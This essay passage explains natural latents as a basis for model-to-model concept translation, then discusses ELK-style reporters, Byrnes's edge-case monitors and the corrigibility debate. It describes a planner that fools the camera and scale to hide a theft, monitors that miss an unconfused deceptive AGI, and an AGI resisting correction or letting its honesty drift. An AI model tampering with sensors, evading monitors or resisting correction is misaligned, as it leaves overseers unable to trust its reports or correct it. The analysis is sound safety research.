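A search for a translation is worthwhile only if there is one to find. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment, with hidden variables of their own. Call Alice's hidden variable Λ_A and Bob's Λ_B. The theorem concerns two things that both agents can observe, X₁ and X₂, and assumes that:

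- both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else; and
- in each model, the hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that the two are independent once its value is known. This is the mediation condition.

Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever hidden variable he uses. She has this guarantee exactly when her variable also meets a redundancy condition, which requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

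The temperature of a gas is a good example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of gas in the same container, you can work out the temperature almost exactly from either one. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

Here is an outline of the proof. Bob's variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so anything they have in common must pass through it. Alice can work out her variable from either of them, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her variable.

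In the reporter's case, Alice could be last month's world model and Bob this month's. Learning changes a model's predictions, but the first assumption requires the two versions to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the owner can choose observations that both still predict in the same way. If "the diamond is in the room" was a natural latent in the old model, the new model's hidden variables must determine it, however much they have changed.

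Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The left side is the average uncertainty, in bits, about Alice's variable when Bob's is known. On the right, ε_med measures how far Bob's variable falls short of perfect mediation, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's variable given only one of the two observables. In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair, and ε_red is about 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

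Nobody has measured how often useful concepts meet these conditions. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some value that each determines with certainty, and are independent given that value. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases are usually approximate, and that some pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. Their examples are things that leave the same trace in many places or persist while other details get scrambled. An undisturbed diamond may qualify, since the camera, a weighing scale and yesterday's footage all carry much the same information about it. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks develop similar representations. This suggests that shared concepts are common, but doesn't show that any particular concept meets the theorem's conditions.

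Tampering is an especially hard case, because it works by making sensors disagree with the facts. Suppose thefts occur in 1% of cases, and 1 theft in 100 fools both the camera and the scale. Either sensor alone then leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.0015 bits about the diamond, so the theorem allows the new model's variable to leave up to 0.003 bits unresolved. A variable that recorded only what the camera shows would leave about 0.0015 bits unresolved and so satisfy the guarantee, yet it would miss every hidden theft. Bounding the average uncertainty does very little to limit errors in rare cases, and a planner that searches for good-looking video will seek out those cases.

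The theorem also bounds how much information is missing, but not how hard it is to extract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The correct translation might exist but be more complex than a human simulator.

### Noticing that the reporter no longer applies

If the owner can't always keep the reporter up to date, the next best thing is a warning. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch an AGI's thoughts and detect an edge case, a situation in which its learned concepts and preferences break down. He suggests several signs:

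- An assessor's predictions spread over a wide range.
- Different assessors diverge in new and unexpected ways.
- The error in the AGI's reward predictions swings between positive and negative as it attends to different aspects of the same plan, much as a person feels torn.
- The world model settles into a state that it had given a very low probability, which suggests confusion.

A similar monitor would help in the rotation example if it ran continuously, because the size of the readings changes before the reporter fails at 45°. At 90° the readings look normal again, so a monitor first switched on then would detect nothing unusual, even though the reporter would be describing the hallway light.

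Byrnes's signs would detect other failures less reliably. A reporter that has never learned about glass copies may be quite confident that one is a diamond. A human simulator is also confident when the lens is covered, because the person it simulates would be. The signs mostly detect confusion, and an AGI that has carefully planned a theft may not be confused.

### What to do at an edge case

Stuart Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for refining a concept as the world, and the AI's understanding of it, changes. This requires detecting edge cases and then deciding what the concept should mean in them, which is harder. For example, there may be no fact about what "human flourishing" means for people who have merged with computers. ARC's narrow questions avoid some of this difficulty, because there is a fact about whether the diamond is in the room. The owner still needs a way to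 learn that fact, and Byrnes has no good answer to what the AGI should do in the meantime.

The most cautious response is to give any thought that triggers the monitor a negative valence, so that the AGI drops it. An AGI that does this too often will do nothing, which makes it useless but also harmless, unless it is in charge of something that needs urgent action, such as an aeroplane on fire. If 2% of thoughts trigger the monitor and a plan takes 100 thoughts, only about 13% of plans will finish without interruption, assuming the alarms are independent. Byrnes expects programmers to reduce the AGI's caution until it starts to get things done, and it isn't clear that the remaining caution would keep people safe.

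The monitor could instead shut the AGI down and print out its neural activity, so programmers could work out what it was thinking and set the valence themselves. At five thoughts a second, the same 2% rate would stop the AGI every ten seconds on average. Byrnes doubts that people would have the speed, staff or tools to keep up. When an image classifier's output is uncertain, people can look at the picture, but an AGI's thoughts may be far harder to show to anyone, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

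People handle such cases by talking to each other, so Byrnes also considers an AGI that wants to ask for clarification. It could use all its intelligence to notice when it was unsure and to explain the difficulty clearly. But "ask for clarification" is also a learned concept with edge cases. The supervisor might be drunk, confused or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question. The monitor was also supposed to protect people from an AGI with the wrong motives, which it can't do if it relies on the AGI having the right ones.

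Researchers disagree about whether a helpful AGI would correct such problems by itself. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that a roughly helpful AGI would want to become more helpful, and would adjust its own preferences in the direction people wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful AGIs to care mainly about how the future turns out, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with accepting correction. Byrnes doesn't fully accept either argument but leans towards pessimism. He thinks an AGI's preferences could drift on points such as what it means for a person to want something, or how closely to monitor itself, without the AGI seeing anything to correct. If its understanding of honesty drifted, its requests for clarification would no longer reliably show what it knew.
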